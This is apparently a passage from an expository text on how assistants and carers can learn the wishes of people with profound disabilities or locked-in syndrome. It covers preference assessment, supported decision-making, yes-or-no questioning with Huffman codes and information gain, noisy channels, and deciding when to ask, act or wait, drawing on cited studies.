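One item was the person's top choice from a standard list of 16. The other was their top choice from 16 items their main caregiver had suggested in as much detail as possible, such as smooth peanut butter on lightly toasted bread. In the assessment, the stronger rewards came from the caregivers' suggestions. But when the caregivers ranked the items in advance, they predicted the person's choices only slightly better for their own list than for the standard one. So caregivers helped most by suggesting good candidates, and the person's own choices were still needed to rank them. An assistant can likewise ask relatives or a language model for candidates and use the person's behaviour to choose among them.

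A fixed list can miss what someone likes. Fisher and colleagues cite a study in which half of the participants strongly preferred at most one item from a standard set. A caregiver's list can also have gaps. In Fisher and colleagues' own study, caregivers had to leave out anything that staff could not provide in a classroom or living area, such as a pony ride, so the top-ranked item was only the best of those that were practical to offer.

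The 1992 comparison found that offering items in pairs separated liked from disliked items more sharply than offering them one at a time, and better predicted which items would work as rewards. This is probably because a person may respond equally readily to two items offered separately, even if they much prefer one, and has to reveal the preference only when the items are offered together.

Prediction is much worse for people who have both profound intellectual disability and severe physical or sensory impairments. In one group, the only people who later worked for a reward had approached at least one item on 80 percent or more of its presentations, and three others who met that standard did not. Those with long-standing difficulties in learning showed no effect, and differed from the rest in how much they moved and how quickly they responded. *Preferences and Reinforcers for Students With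 Profound Multiple Disabilities* (2001) therefore changed the items, trials and sessions to suit such students.

A person who makes no choice may not care, may be unable to move in time, or may not have grasped that moving brings the item. The standard five-second limit is likely to be too short for some people. The man who answered with a thumb button typically took 12 seconds to press it, so this routine would have recorded most of his choices as indifference. Before concluding that someone has no preferences, an assistant should measure how long that person usually takes to respond and set the limit accordingly.

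### Supporting an adult's decisions

A therapist can offer someone juice or a mirror as often as necessary, but can't repeatedly offer a move to a new home. Adults with profound disabilities still face such decisions. Traditionally, a guardian made them according to the person's *best interests*, meaning what the guardian judged to be good for the person.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, challenges this practice. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and requires states to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention told states to replace guardianship and similar regimes with *supported decision-making*, in which others help the person to decide. The committee says that if nobody can determine what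 the person wants even after significant efforts, the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must replace best interests as the standard.

Supporters often begin with a communication dictionary, a written list of what the person does, what people who know them think it means, and how to respond. An entry might say that a woman goes stiff when she dislikes something. The observation and the interpretation belong in separate columns, because staff may agree that she stiffens at the door of the day centre but disagree about why. Agreement among supporters is better evidence if each writes down an interpretation before they discuss it, since otherwise one persuasive person may have convinced the rest.

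Supporters can also let the person experience the options in a distant decision. If the woman may move to one of two houses, they could arrange several stays in each and record how she sleeps, what she eats and how often she stiffens or smiles. Somebody who doesn't know which house the family favours could score the recordings. They would learn little from the first visit to each house, since she might only be reacting to a strange place.

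Critics object that this disguises substituted judgment, the standard that surrogates already follow. Under both standards, somebody else draws a conclusion from evidence about the person. A person with a profound disability may have given no evidence relevant to a decision such as whether to have heart surgery. A supporter who then calls the result the person's own decision is harder to challenge. Governments have not settled the matter either. Australia, Canada and Norway each declared when they ratified the convention that they understood it to allow substitute decision-making in some circumstances.

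Defenders reply that the two standards differ in effect, because a guardian's decision can end the inquiry, while an interpretation remains open to correction by whatever the person does next. Interpretation also rules out reasons that have nothing to do with her, such as one house being easier to staff. This reply is good for the choice of house, where her behaviour after moving in will show whether the supporters were right, but weak for surgery, where she can't reveal a preference in advance or reverse the operation afterwards. The honest course for surgery is to record that the evidence didn't settle the question and who then made the decision. Even surrogates who can draw on years of conversation with a patient misjudge the patient's preferences about a third of the time, so supporters with no conversations to draw on have little reason to be confident.

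"Will" and "preferences" can also conflict. A man may flinch from every injection but still have come willingly to the clinic for years. The flinch shows his preference at that moment, while his attendance may show a more lasting will to be treated, or only that he enjoys the minibus ride. Staff could check whether he boards as eagerly for the clinic as for other destinations, provided he can tell where the bus is going.

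### How the standard differs for a child

A toddler's refusal has a different legal weight. Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. Article 12 gives every child who can form views the right to express them in all matters affecting the child, and requires adults to give those views due weight according to age and maturity. In its 2009 guidance, the committee that monitors the convention set no minimum age for this right and asked adults to recognise non-verbal communication, including play, body language, facial expressions and drawing.

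The two standards can require different responses to the same signal. If a two-year-old pushes away a toothbrush, a parent should notice the refusal, perhaps try a softer brush, and then brush the teeth anyway. If a woman of 40 with a profound disability does the same, her supporters should look much longer for a way of cleaning her teeth that she accepts, and would need a strong justification for using force. An assistant could be equally confident in both cases that the person doesn't want this, so it also needs to know their legal position. In an assistance game, a toddler's wishes should be only part of the assistant's objective.

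### Does alignment require language?

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, whether the agent is a human or a machine. If that is right, nobody can robustly serve the people in this section. The main argument has three premises:

1. Aligning an AI system is a *principal–agent problem*, the kind that can arise whenever one party acts on behalf of another.
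2. Such problems come fundamentally from gaps in information, and not from conflicting values as such.
3. Language is uniquely good at closing those gaps, because people can combine its parts to say anything as precisely as they need to.

LaCroix supports the second premise with a result from economics. If the principal knows everything the agent knows, the principal can write a contract that makes even a selfish agent behave as the principal would. A gap in information can cause failure even when values match. For example, if one person thinks of a number and both win a prize when the other guesses it, they will usually lose even though they want the same thing.

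The economic result assumes a principal who can offer and enforce a contract. LaCroix acknowledges that the model is an idealisation, which matters a great deal here. Suppose an aide knows that a resident hates the television but leaves it on because he likes it. She can't reward him, dismiss him or complain. When a principal has so little power, it matters whether the agent cares about her, however much each of them knows.

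Infant care is the obvious counterexample to the conclusion. LaCroix cites children as proof that people can align the values of intelligent beings they don't fully control, but there the child is the agent, learning the parents' values. When a mother feeds her infant, the infant is the principal and she is the agent, and they often succeed without a shared language. LaCroix can reply that simple signals are enough for simple values, and that the claim concerns complex ones. Parents also use language to learn from doctors, grandparents and books what a fever means or which foods are dangerous. Language may therefore be necessary for infant care, but not between the principal and the agent.

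Profound disability gives LaCroix's claim more support. Gestures and choices work well for things in the room and badly for things far away or in the future. LaCroix similarly argues that as people's dealings spread out over space and time during human evolution, they needed richer communication to report what had happened elsewhere. The woman choosing between houses can try both, but she can't experience death or the results of surgery before a decision is made. The best interpretation of her will is also weakest for decisions about these outcomes.

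The claim would be untestable if every success without language counted as a case of simple values. A fair test would require deciding in advance which preferences are complex, such as all those about things the person has never experienced. By that measure, the evidence favours a weaker claim that LaCroix also defends, that language is highly valuable for alignment. Carers can learn a great deal without language, though more slowly, but there are some preferences they cannot learn.

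### Can AI learn preferences from behaviour?

LaCroix also argues that behaviour alone is too ambiguous to reveal values, since many goals can explain the same actions, and that asking people is much faster than watching them. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this ambiguity impairs current AI models. In a simulated home, a model saw three episodes of someone's behaviour and then received a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple". It had to work out the relevant habit, such as where this person keeps certain foods, and plan accordingly in a new room. The researchers counted the edits needed to turn the model's list of actions into the correct one.

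| Preferences about where things go and how to handle them | Gemini 3.1 Pro, from video | GPT-5.5, from written logs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plans directly from the three episodes | 8.7 edits | 6.1 edits |
| First states the preference it has inferred, then plans | 4.3 edits | 2.4 edits |
| Receives the true preference in words | 0.2 edits | 0.1 edits |

The last row supports LaCroix's point about speed, because one sentence from the user removed nearly all the errors. But language can help even when the user says nothing about the preference. In the middle row, the models made less than half as many errors when they put their own inference into words before acting. A carer who writes "stiffens when the room is loud" in a communication dictionary may benefit in the same way, because the sentence is easier to apply in a new building than the memory of a particular afternoon, and another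 carer can check it.

Xu and colleagues could count errors exactly because they had built the simulation and knew which preference lay behind each episode. Nobody can know with that certainty what a person with a profound disability means. ReCANVo, a collection that Johnson, Narain and colleagues published in 2023, contains more than 7,000 sounds from eight people who speak few or no words. A family member who knew the person well labelled the sounds as they happened, for instance as frustration, delight or a request. A program trained on these labels can learn to predict how the family would label a new sound, which would be useful to a new aide. But if a mother has mistaken pain for frustration, the program will reproduce her mistake, and a test against her labels will count it as correct.

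Better labels would come from occasions when the cause is known independently. If an X-ray shows that a man has had a broken wrist since Tuesday, the sounds he has made since then are examples of how he sounds in pain, whatever his carers thought at the time. Paired choices can also provide labels, because they show which of two things he chose without anyone interpreting a sound. Such examples will always be few, so they are best kept for testing a program that has learned from the family's labels.

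## Choosing the next yes-or-no question

Someone who can reliably signal yes or no can answer questions about anything, but each answer takes time and effort. How much they can communicate before they tire depends on which questions the assistant asks and in what order.

### Partner-assisted scanning

In *partner-assisted scanning*, a partner reads out options and the person signals at the right one. *Comparison of tactile, auditory, and visual modality for brain-computer interface use* (Kaufmann, Holz and Kübler, 2013) describes a 46-year-old Italian woman who spelled this way. A brainstem stroke seven years earlier had left her with reliable control of only her vertical eye movements, so she looked up for yes and down for no. Her alphabet had four groups, ordered by their importance in everyday Italian: the vowels, then B to G, H to P, and Q to Z. Her partner said "first, second, third,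 fourth" until she looked up, and then read out the letters in that group until she looked up again.

An A takes two prompts and a Z takes ten. If all 21 letters were equally common, she would need an average of 5.7 prompts per letter, compared with 11 if her partner read through the alphabet. In practice she does better, because the vowels come first and are common in Italian.

The method's main weakness is that it needs a partner. The woman told the researchers that she had once been in pain with nobody to read out the letters. In *Writing Blindly in Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome* (Caligari, Giardini and Guenzi, 2022), a computer did the partner's job. The patient, called Lisa in the paper, could not keep her eyes still enough to use a screen. A synthetic voice read out six groups of letters and commands, and she pressed a switch with her thumb to make her selections. She wrote a character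 every 4.55 seconds on average, slightly slower than with her carer, but she could write alone and nobody suggested words to her.

### Huffman codes

The order of the options matters more when some are much more likely than others. Suppose the man with ALS may want one of eight things tonight, with the probabilities in the table. An aide who asks about them one at a time, from most to least likely, needs 3.05 questions on average. The reverse order takes 5.6.

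| Wish | Probability | Questions, one wish at a time | Questions, Huffman code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head moved | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| Gel on his eyes | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Radio on | 0.15 | 3 | 3 |
| Socks | 0.10 | 4 | 3 |
| A drink | 0.10 | 5 | 3 |
| A blanket | 0.05 | 6 | 4 |
| Window open | 0.05 | 7 | 5 |
| Light off | 0.05 | 7 | 5 |
| **Average** | | **3.05** | **2.75** |

The last column comes from a method that David Huffman published in 1952:

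1. Join the two least likely items into a group and add their probabilities.
2. Treat that group as a single item, and repeat until everything is in one group.
3. Undo the joins in reverse order, asking each time which of the two parts contains the wish.

No other error-free set of yes-or-no questions takes fewer questions on average. The entropy of the eight wishes is 2.71 bits. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) restates the classical result that the average number of questions with a Huffman code is at least the entropy and less than the entropy plus one.

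Huffman's method can produce odd questions, such as "Is it the gel, the socks or a drink?" But only the number of questions needed to reach each wish affects the average, so the aide can regroup the wishes as long as those numbers stay the same. The aide could begin with "Is it your head or your eyes?" If the answer is no, the aide asks "Is it the radio or the socks?", and after another no, asks about the drink, the blanket and the window in turn. Dagan and colleagues prove that for any list in a fixed order, two kinds of question, "Is it above this line?" and "Is it this one?", are enough to keep the average within one question of the entropy.

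In this scheme the aide never asks about the light, but infers it from five noes in a row, which is risky if silence counts as a no. Requiring a yes to the final question is safer. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) proves that even with this rule, the lowest possible average number of questions stays between the entropy and the entropy plus one.

The shortest code is not always the fastest to use. In *Scanning methods and language modeling for binary switch typing*, Roark, de Villiers and colleagues (2010) asked ten people without disabilities to type by pressing a single button when a computer highlighted their letter on a grid. In *Huffman scanning*, the computer highlighted whichever group of letters the code required, using a language model to predict the next letter from the previous ones. In the simpler version, it highlighted one letter at a time, starting with the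 most likely. Huffman scanning should have needed 2.6 yes-or-no signals per character, compared with 3.4 for the simpler version, but people actually needed 4.3 and 4.2, and typed about 23 characters a minute with both. They missed their letter or chose wrongly more often with Huffman scanning, probably because the right letter was harder to spot in a scattered group. A tired or confused patient may well do better with one letter at a time.

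### Expected information gain

A Huffman code requires a complete list of possible wishes with their probabilities. An assistant that makes up questions as it goes along needs a way to compare them. The usual measure is *expected information gain*, which is how far a question is expected to reduce uncertainty about the goal:

EIG = H(goal) − Σ P(answer) × H(goal | answer)

H(goal) is the entropy before the question, and the sum is the average entropy left after it. Their difference also equals the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy the answer would still have if the assistant knew the goal.

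The second form shows why some questions are useless. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program trying to guess a famous person. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is very uncertain, with an entropy of 0.89 bits. But 0.88 bits would remain even if the program knew who the person was, so the question gains only 0.01 bits. "Is this person European?" gains 0.80 bits, because the answer is uncertain beforehand but clear for almost any particular person.

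If every answer is correct and every question is clear, the goal determines the answer. The information gained from a question then equals the entropy of its answer, which is highest, at one bit, when yes and no are equally likely, so the best single question splits the probability in half. "Is it your head or your eyes?" gains one bit, while "Do you want the window open?" gains 0.29 bits.

Splitting the probability in half with each question is a good rule, but it doesn't always minimize the average number of questions. Suppose five possible goals have probabilities 0.35, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16 and 0.15. If the assistant first groups the first goal with the last, it splits the probability exactly in half and needs 2.33 questions on average. If it first asks about the most likely goal, the split is less even, but the average falls to 2.30. The rule also assumes that only identifying the goal matters.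 If some mistakes are much worse than others, the assistant should ask about those first, even when the answer is fairly predictable.

Language models can suggest possible goals and questions, but they are worse at keeping track of the answers. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o often proposed goals that earlier answers had ruled out, and became too confident in a few goals. Their method discards the goals that contradict an answer, treats the rest as equally likely, and asks the model's suggested question with the highest expected information gain. In games of twenty questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over just telling the model to play. More recent work, such as *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026), trains the model itself to ask informative questions.

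### When answers may be wrong

When the channel makes errors, the assistant should lower the probability of goals that conflict with an answer rather than discard them, because one wrong answer would otherwise eliminate the right goal for good. Suppose the man with eight possible wishes answers over a channel that is right 90 percent of the time. After a yes to "Is it your head or your eyes?", the probabilities are 0.54 for the head, 0.36 for the eyes and 0.10 for everything else. A yes to "Is it your head?" then raises the head to 0.91. An aide who stops asking at 90 percent confidence can now act, while one who stops at 95 percent has to ask again. Another yes to the same question would raise the head to 0.99.

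Roark and colleagues handle mistaken button presses in the same way. They multiply the probability of each letter in the selected group by the chance that the press was correct, multiply the rest by the chance that it was an error, and build a new Huffman code from the result. A letter missed by accident therefore soon comes up again.

Halving the probability is still the best policy if errors are equally likely in both directions. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) restates Jedynak's proof of this. Halving is also nearly the best policy when one error is more likely than the other. If four in ten noes from the man with the thumb button arrive as a yes, the ideal question has a 59 percent chance that the true answer is yes. That question gains 0.41 bits, while an even split gains 0.40.

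The simplest protection against errors is to repeat every question, but this is wasteful. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, studied how many questions are necessary when at most k answers are false. For n equally likely items, the best strategy takes roughly

log₂ n + k log₂ log₂ n

questions. Finding one item in a million takes about 20 questions with no false answers and about 24 if one may be false, whereas asking everything twice takes at least 40. The saving comes from later questions that both narrow the search and check earlier answers.

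Repeating a question also doesn't help if the person misunderstood it, since they will probably misunderstand it again. The aide should rephrase it or group the possible wishes differently. For example, if the person answered no to "Are you cold?", the aide can check that answer by asking "Is it something on your bed?", which avoids the words the person may have misunderstood.

### A twenty-questions speller

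*A 20-Questions-Based Binary Spelling Interface for Communication Systems* (Tonin, Birbaumer and Chaudhary, 2018) describes a speller designed for completely locked-in people whose answers are right only 70 percent of the time. That figure came largely from near-infrared research whose main paper was later retracted by the journal. The person thinks of a sentence, and the program tries to find it on a stored list.

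Each sentence has a weight for every question, which is positive if the expected answer is yes and negative if it is no. After each answer, the program raises the scores of the sentences that fit and lowers the scores of those that don't. The change is twice as large for a sentence that has fitted every answer so far. The program then asks the question that most evenly divides the sentences with positive scores. After 20 questions, it offers its three best guesses.

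The researchers put the speller on a website and asked healthy visitors to imagine being completely locked in. The visitors played 92 games, and by the end the list had grown to 91 sentences and 138 questions. In 47 games the sentence was already on the list, and the program found it in 31, 21 times on the first guess. In simulations with errors in the answers, the program always found the sentence when every answer was right, but it succeeded 57 percent of the time when 80 percent were right and about 40 percent of the time when 70 percent were.

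Better questions could not have made the speller reliable when only 70 percent of answers were correct. Picking one of 91 equally likely sentences takes 6.5 bits, and 20 such answers carry at most 2.4. The speller would need at least 55 questions, which would take 18 minutes at the 20 seconds per answer that the researchers assume. They also calculate that the speller produces a character every 17 seconds, faster than a conventional brain-controlled speller, but this counts every attempt as a success. At a 40 percent success rate, it would produce one correct character about every 42 seconds, and the person would still have to reject the wrong guesses with the same unreliable answers.

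The website's visitors had no faulty channel, but the researchers estimate that they gave the expected answer at most about 85 percent of the time, presumably because people understood some questions differently. For the sentence "I sleep a lot", for example, the answer to "Is it positive?" depends on how someone feels about sleep. A list that a family has written with one patient should do better, because they can agree on what each question means.

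### Several noisy presses per choice

Pressing a switch can convey more than a yes if the computer measures exactly when the person presses it. *Nomon*, an interface for people who can operate only one switch, puts a small clock next to every letter, word or picture. The hands all turn at the same speed but point in different directions. The person watches the clock next to the item they want and presses the switch when its hand reaches noon.

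Nomon then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the options whose hands were near noon. It resets the clocks so that the hands of the most likely options are far apart, and waits for another press. Once one option is probable enough, Nomon selects it. The program also learns how early or late the person tends to press, so someone who is always a little late doesn't need extra presses, but someone whose timing varies does.

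*A Performance Evaluation of Nomon* (Bonaker, Vertanen and colleagues, 2022) compared Nomon with row-column scanning, in which a computer highlights each row of a grid and then each item in the chosen row. Thirteen people without motor impairments used both over ten sessions. They operated the switch by moving their heads in front of a webcam, which made their reactions roughly as slow as those of people who depend on switches.

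| | Nomon | Row-column scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 3.10 | 2.69 |
| Presses per character | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| Pictures selected per minute, from 60 | 6.64 | 4.88 |
| Presses per picture | 3.50 | 2.22 |

Choosing one of 60 equally likely pictures takes 5.9 bits, so each press in Nomon supplied about 1.7 bits, more than a yes-or-no answer can. Scanning needs fewer presses because the person also communicates by waiting. Nomon therefore suits someone who finds waiting tedious and pressing easy, but not someone whose thumb tires quickly.

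The researchers also tested Nomon with a person with spinal muscular atrophy and 14 years' experience of scanning, who reached 4.14 words a minute after 80 minutes of practice. The same person reported typing 13 words a minute with their usual, heavily customised scanning software. Years of adapting a system to one person can evidently matter more than the choice of method.

### Letter and word prediction

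A language model can shorten any of these searches by estimating how likely each possible next letter or word is. In Roark and colleagues' experiment, Huffman scanning produced 12.5 characters a minute when the code was based only on how common each letter is, and 23.4 when it was also based on the preceding letters.

Modern language models predict text better. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Gaines and Vertanen, 2025) tested a fairly small model that could plausibly run on a user's own device. After further training on everyday conversation, the model left about 1.1 bits of uncertainty per character, compared with 4.8 if all 28 symbols were equally likely. In principle, someone could write ordinary text with little more than one error-free yes-or-no answer per character.

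Another simulation tested a keyboard that always offers five words, with a user who never makes a mistake. The model saved 65.2 percent of keystrokes, compared with 59.7 percent for an older statistical model. At one second per selection, a typical spoken sentence would take 13.1 seconds with the newer model, 16.0 with the older one, and 40 without predictions. Real users will save less time, because they have to read the suggestions and sometimes pick the wrong one.

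Prediction reduces the number of bits needed to select likely words but increases the number needed for unlikely ones. If the model gives the right letter a probability of one in a thousand, selecting it takes ten bits, about twice as many as with no model. On a noisy channel, the person may have to answer against the prediction several times before the system selects the right letter. In Bonaker and colleagues' study, a third of the phrases contained one word that was not in the language model's vocabulary. People typed these phrases at 2.32 words a minute with Nomon, compared with 3.48 for the others. With scanning, the drop was slightly larger, from 3.07 to 1.90.

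Such words, like a grandchild's name or a new symptom, often matter most. A model can also be wrong about a person's whole style. Gaines and Vertanen found that training their model on everyday conversation made it slightly worse at predicting the text of talks by a person with ALS.

A designer can limit the damage by reserving a small share of the probability for every letter. If the model's predictions get 95 percent and all 28 symbols share the other 5 percent equally, no letter takes more than 9.2 bits, while a predictable letter takes at most 0.07 bits more than before. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a system could also rely less on its language model when the user starts making more corrections. It recommends testing communication aids with phrases that contain rare words, because testing only common words would not reveal the problem.

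### Yes-saying and leading questions

Some errors come from the question itself. *Yes-saying*, which psychologists call acquiescence, is the tendency to agree regardless of the question. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation, which is that people first accept a statement in order to understand it, and then need further effort to reject it. An exhausted person may stop after accepting it.

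Researchers have long regarded yes-saying as a trait of people with intellectual disabilities. *Questioning the answer* presents a critique by Rapley and Antaki, who closely examined conversations with people with these disabilities and argued that the way questions are asked is often responsible. If a carer repeats a question after every no, for example, the person may reasonably conclude that no was the wrong answer. Any assistant that repeats questions to correct errors could give the same impression, so it should explain why it is asking again and sometimes check a yes as well as a no.

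A leading question adds to the pressure. "You'd like the radio on, wouldn't you?" shows the person which answer the aide expects, and a partner who completes half-spelled words has much the same effect. An assistant can avoid this by wording every option the same way ("Radio?", "Window?") and not saying which one it thinks is most likely.

The standard remedy for yes-saying is to ask the question in reverse as well. This also catches the missing presses of the man with the thumb button. Suppose a woman is equally likely to want the light on or off, and three times in ten she says yes regardless. Asking only "Do you want the light on?" gets a misleading yes 15 percent of the time. Adding "Do you want it off?" shows which she wants 70 percent of the time and never misleads, provided that yes-saying is her only source of error.

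*Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* argues that reversing the wording of a question is almost never a good way to deal with biased answers. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* reports that people with cognitive limitations find negative wording harder to understand, and that harder questions produce more biased answers. These objections are strongest against questions such as "Do you not want the light on?", where even the meaning of a yes is unclear, so a reversed question should name the opposite ("off", "colder", "leave it") instead of adding a "not". The objections also concern questionnaires, where a researcher usually adds up the answers afterwards, but an aide who gets a yes to both a question and its reverse can notice the contradiction at once and ask differently.

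### None of these

Even the best sequence of questions fails if the right answer isn't on the list. This happened in 45 of the 92 games on Tonin and colleagues' website. In those games, the program still asked its 20 questions and made three wrong guesses.

The remedy is to turn the probability reserved for unlisted goals into an option, "none of these", that the person can always choose. Giving this option a 10 percent probability alongside the eight wishes raises the lowest possible average number of questions only from 2.75 to 2.96. If the person has answered no, without error, about the head, the eyes, the radio and the socks, "none of these" is the most likely option left, and the aide should ask about it next.

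After a yes to "none of these", someone who can spell should go back to letters, which are slow but can express anything. If the person can't spell, the aide can ask broader questions, such as whether the message concerns their body, the room or another person. Once the aide has worked out the message, they should add it to the list so that it takes only a few questions next time.

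## Deciding whether to ask, act or wait

Even a well-chosen question costs the person time and effort, so an assistant also has to decide whether to ask it at all. The *value of information* is how much better the assistant can expect its next action to be if it hears the answer first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it as

VoI(question) = Σ P(answer) × V(belief after that answer) − V(belief now)

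V is the expected worth of the best action the assistant could take with a given belief. The assistant should ask if the value of the best question exceeds the burden of answering it. Otherwise it should take the best action available, which may be to do nothing.

Suppose an aide thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the man with ALS wants his head turned to the left and a 20 percent chance that he wants it turned to the right. Turning it the way he wants is worth 1. Turning it the other way is worth −4, because it hurts and someone has to undo it. Leaving it alone is worth 0. The expected value of turning it left now is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so acting is no better than waiting.

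The aide could first ask "Left?" over a channel that is right 86.6 percent of the time. A yes raises the probability of left to 0.96, and the aide turns the head. A no lowers it to 0.38, which isn't enough to justify turning the head either way, so the aide leaves it alone. The expected value is now

0.8 × 0.866 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.134 × 4, or about 0.59.

Asking is therefore worthwhile as long as the burden of answering, for the man, is less than 0.59. If the channel is right 70 percent of the time, that limit falls to 0.32. An error-free answer would be worth 1, because the aide could then act on a "no" as well.

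To use these numbers, the aide has to weigh the man's effort against his discomfort. If turning his head the right way spares him 30 minutes of discomfort, asking is worthwhile only if the effort of answering is equivalent to less than about 18 minutes of discomfort, or 10 minutes at 70 percent accuracy. A yes or no takes far less than that. Spelling out a 20-character explanation with his implant would take him about 19 minutes. Even if the explanation settled the matter and spared him the full 30 minutes, he would be only 11 minutes better off, which is less than he gains from the yes-or-no question. The aide should also give the man's effort more weight as he tires, and take into account whatever else he could have said with the same strength.

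Waiting can also mean asking later. The man's accuracy varied from day to day. Suppose he has the strength for only one question, and his channel conveys his answer correctly 70 percent of the time today but will probably be back at 86.6 percent tomorrow. Postponing the question makes it worth 0.27 more, so the aide should wait if another night in the same position would harm him by less than that.

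### Informative questions that change nothing

Expected information gain, the usual measure for choosing questions, doesn't account for what the assistant will do with the answer. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights that arrive at different times but belong to the same airline. Asking whether the user has to arrive by a certain time can affect the choice, while asking which airline they prefer can't, even though it may reveal a lot about them.

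A question can also be valuable when its answer is fairly predictable. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the man is in pain, which would do him 10 units of harm if nobody noticed. He is also equally likely to want either of two radio stations, and the wrong one would do him 0.1 units of harm. If he answers without error, asking about the station yields a full bit of information but prevents only 0.05 units of expected harm. Asking about pain yields 0.29 bits and prevents 0.5 units.

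The same difference appears when the aide repeats a question. If the man's answers are 86.6 percent accurate and he has said yes to "Left?", asking again would gain 0.07 bits but would be worth nothing. Another yes would not change the plan, and a no would only return the aide's confidence in left to 0.8, where turning left and waiting are equally good. But if he has said no, asking again is worth 0.33, because a second no would make the aide 91 percent sure that he wants his head turned right. With these payoffs, the aide should turn his head left after a yes but ask again after a no.

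An assistant that looks only one answer ahead can give up too soon. When answers are 70 percent accurate, a "no" leaves the probability of "left" at 63 percent, and no single further answer would justify turning the head either way. A one-step calculation therefore gives the next question no value. But two yeses in a row would raise the probability to 90 percent, and the chance to ask twice is worth 0.18.

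### How REVOIR decides

REVOIR, the method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues developed for open-ended requests, has a language model estimate the probabilities and payoffs at every turn. In their test on ambiguous factual questions, it works as follows:

1. The model proposes and weights five things the user might mean.
2. It drafts a response and scores it against each possible meaning. The weighted average, minus the cost of reading the response, is the value of acting now.
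3. It drafts five questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a user with each meaning would give, updates the weights, drafts a new response and scores that.
4. It averages these scores and subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer.
5. If the best question is worth more than acting, REVOIR asks it and starts again. Otherwise it gives its response.

Messages carry no penalty up to a chosen word limit. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily and equals the value of a perfect response at twice the limit. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can give up too soon in the way just described.

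The researchers also tested REVOIR in ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where an assistant cooks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 percent of preferences for new users and 59 percent for users whose preferences were among the examples in its prompt. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50 percent, so some of its advantage came from knowing what other users liked. It still roughly matched an assistant that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

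In this test, however, each question reduced the reward by only 0.0005, compared with a maximum reward of 1. The result is good evidence that REVOIR chooses useful questions, but not that it stops asking at the right time when the penalty is larger. Dong and colleagues varied the penalty for a similar method that asks only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. Their AI had to guess an animal or diagnose a disease, and a correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct animal guess. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, their method scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best of the simpler rules, which the researchers had tuned for each penalty. At 0.10, it scored 1.38 and the best rule scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0.

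This assistant presumably overestimated the value of its questions, because with accurate estimates it would not, on average, do worse by asking than by staying silent. Such overestimates are worrying when answering takes the principal a lot of effort. A designer could correct for them by comparing the gains the assistant predicted from past questions with the actual gains.

Leaving the decision to a general reasoning model doesn't solve the problem. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini decide when to ask, it rarely asked for clarification at any reasoning setting above "low", and its answers improved only slightly and irregularly. The models seem to use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to check whether they have understood the question.

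Sometimes an assistant can cover several possible meanings of a request instead of asking which one is meant. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film. With answers like this, it outscored every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. A locked-in person who can listen to such a list may find the right item without sending any bits. This doesn't work for most physical actions, because they can't be combined in the same way. An aide can't turn someone's head left and right at the same time.

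### Letting the person correct a guess

An assistant can also act first and let the person correct it. Corrections provide information too, so REVOIR adds their expected benefit to the value of acting. In the tests on ambiguous questions with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR asked fewer questions at every word limit when simulated users could correct it. The average fell from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation at the highest limit and from 1.9 to 1.0 at the lowest. The combined number of answers and corrections from users fell at six of the seven limits but rose slightly at the lowest, from 1.9 to 2.2.

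Acting first saves effort because the user has to respond only when the guess is wrong. If an aide is 90 percent sure that the man wants the radio on, asking means he has to answer every night, while switching it on means he has to correct the aide only about one night in ten.

This advantage shrinks when the person can send only a few bits. REVOIR's simulated users corrected it with a whole sentence that pointed towards what they meant. A man who can only say no to the radio has ruled out one wish, and the aide still has to ask about the others. The person must also be able to start the correction. The Italian woman who was once in pain with nobody to read her the letters could not have corrected anyone. An aide serving someone like her has to come back and ask "Is that right?", and answering takes her as much effort as answering a question beforehand would have.

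People may also correct an assistant less after it has asked them something. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. The assistant followed those preferences, but two of its three responses broke a requirement stated in the instructions, for example by proposing delivery in two weeks when the lock had to be in place within one.

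People who had answered questions accepted 52 percent of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39 percent for the other group. They also spent less time reviewing each response, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. They accepted 60 percent of the faulty responses when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43 percent when it didn't. They also accepted more of the correct responses, so the questions seem to have made them more willing to accept responses in general. An assistant that has just asked for clarification should therefore rely less on the person to catch its mistakes.

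### Training an assistant to ask

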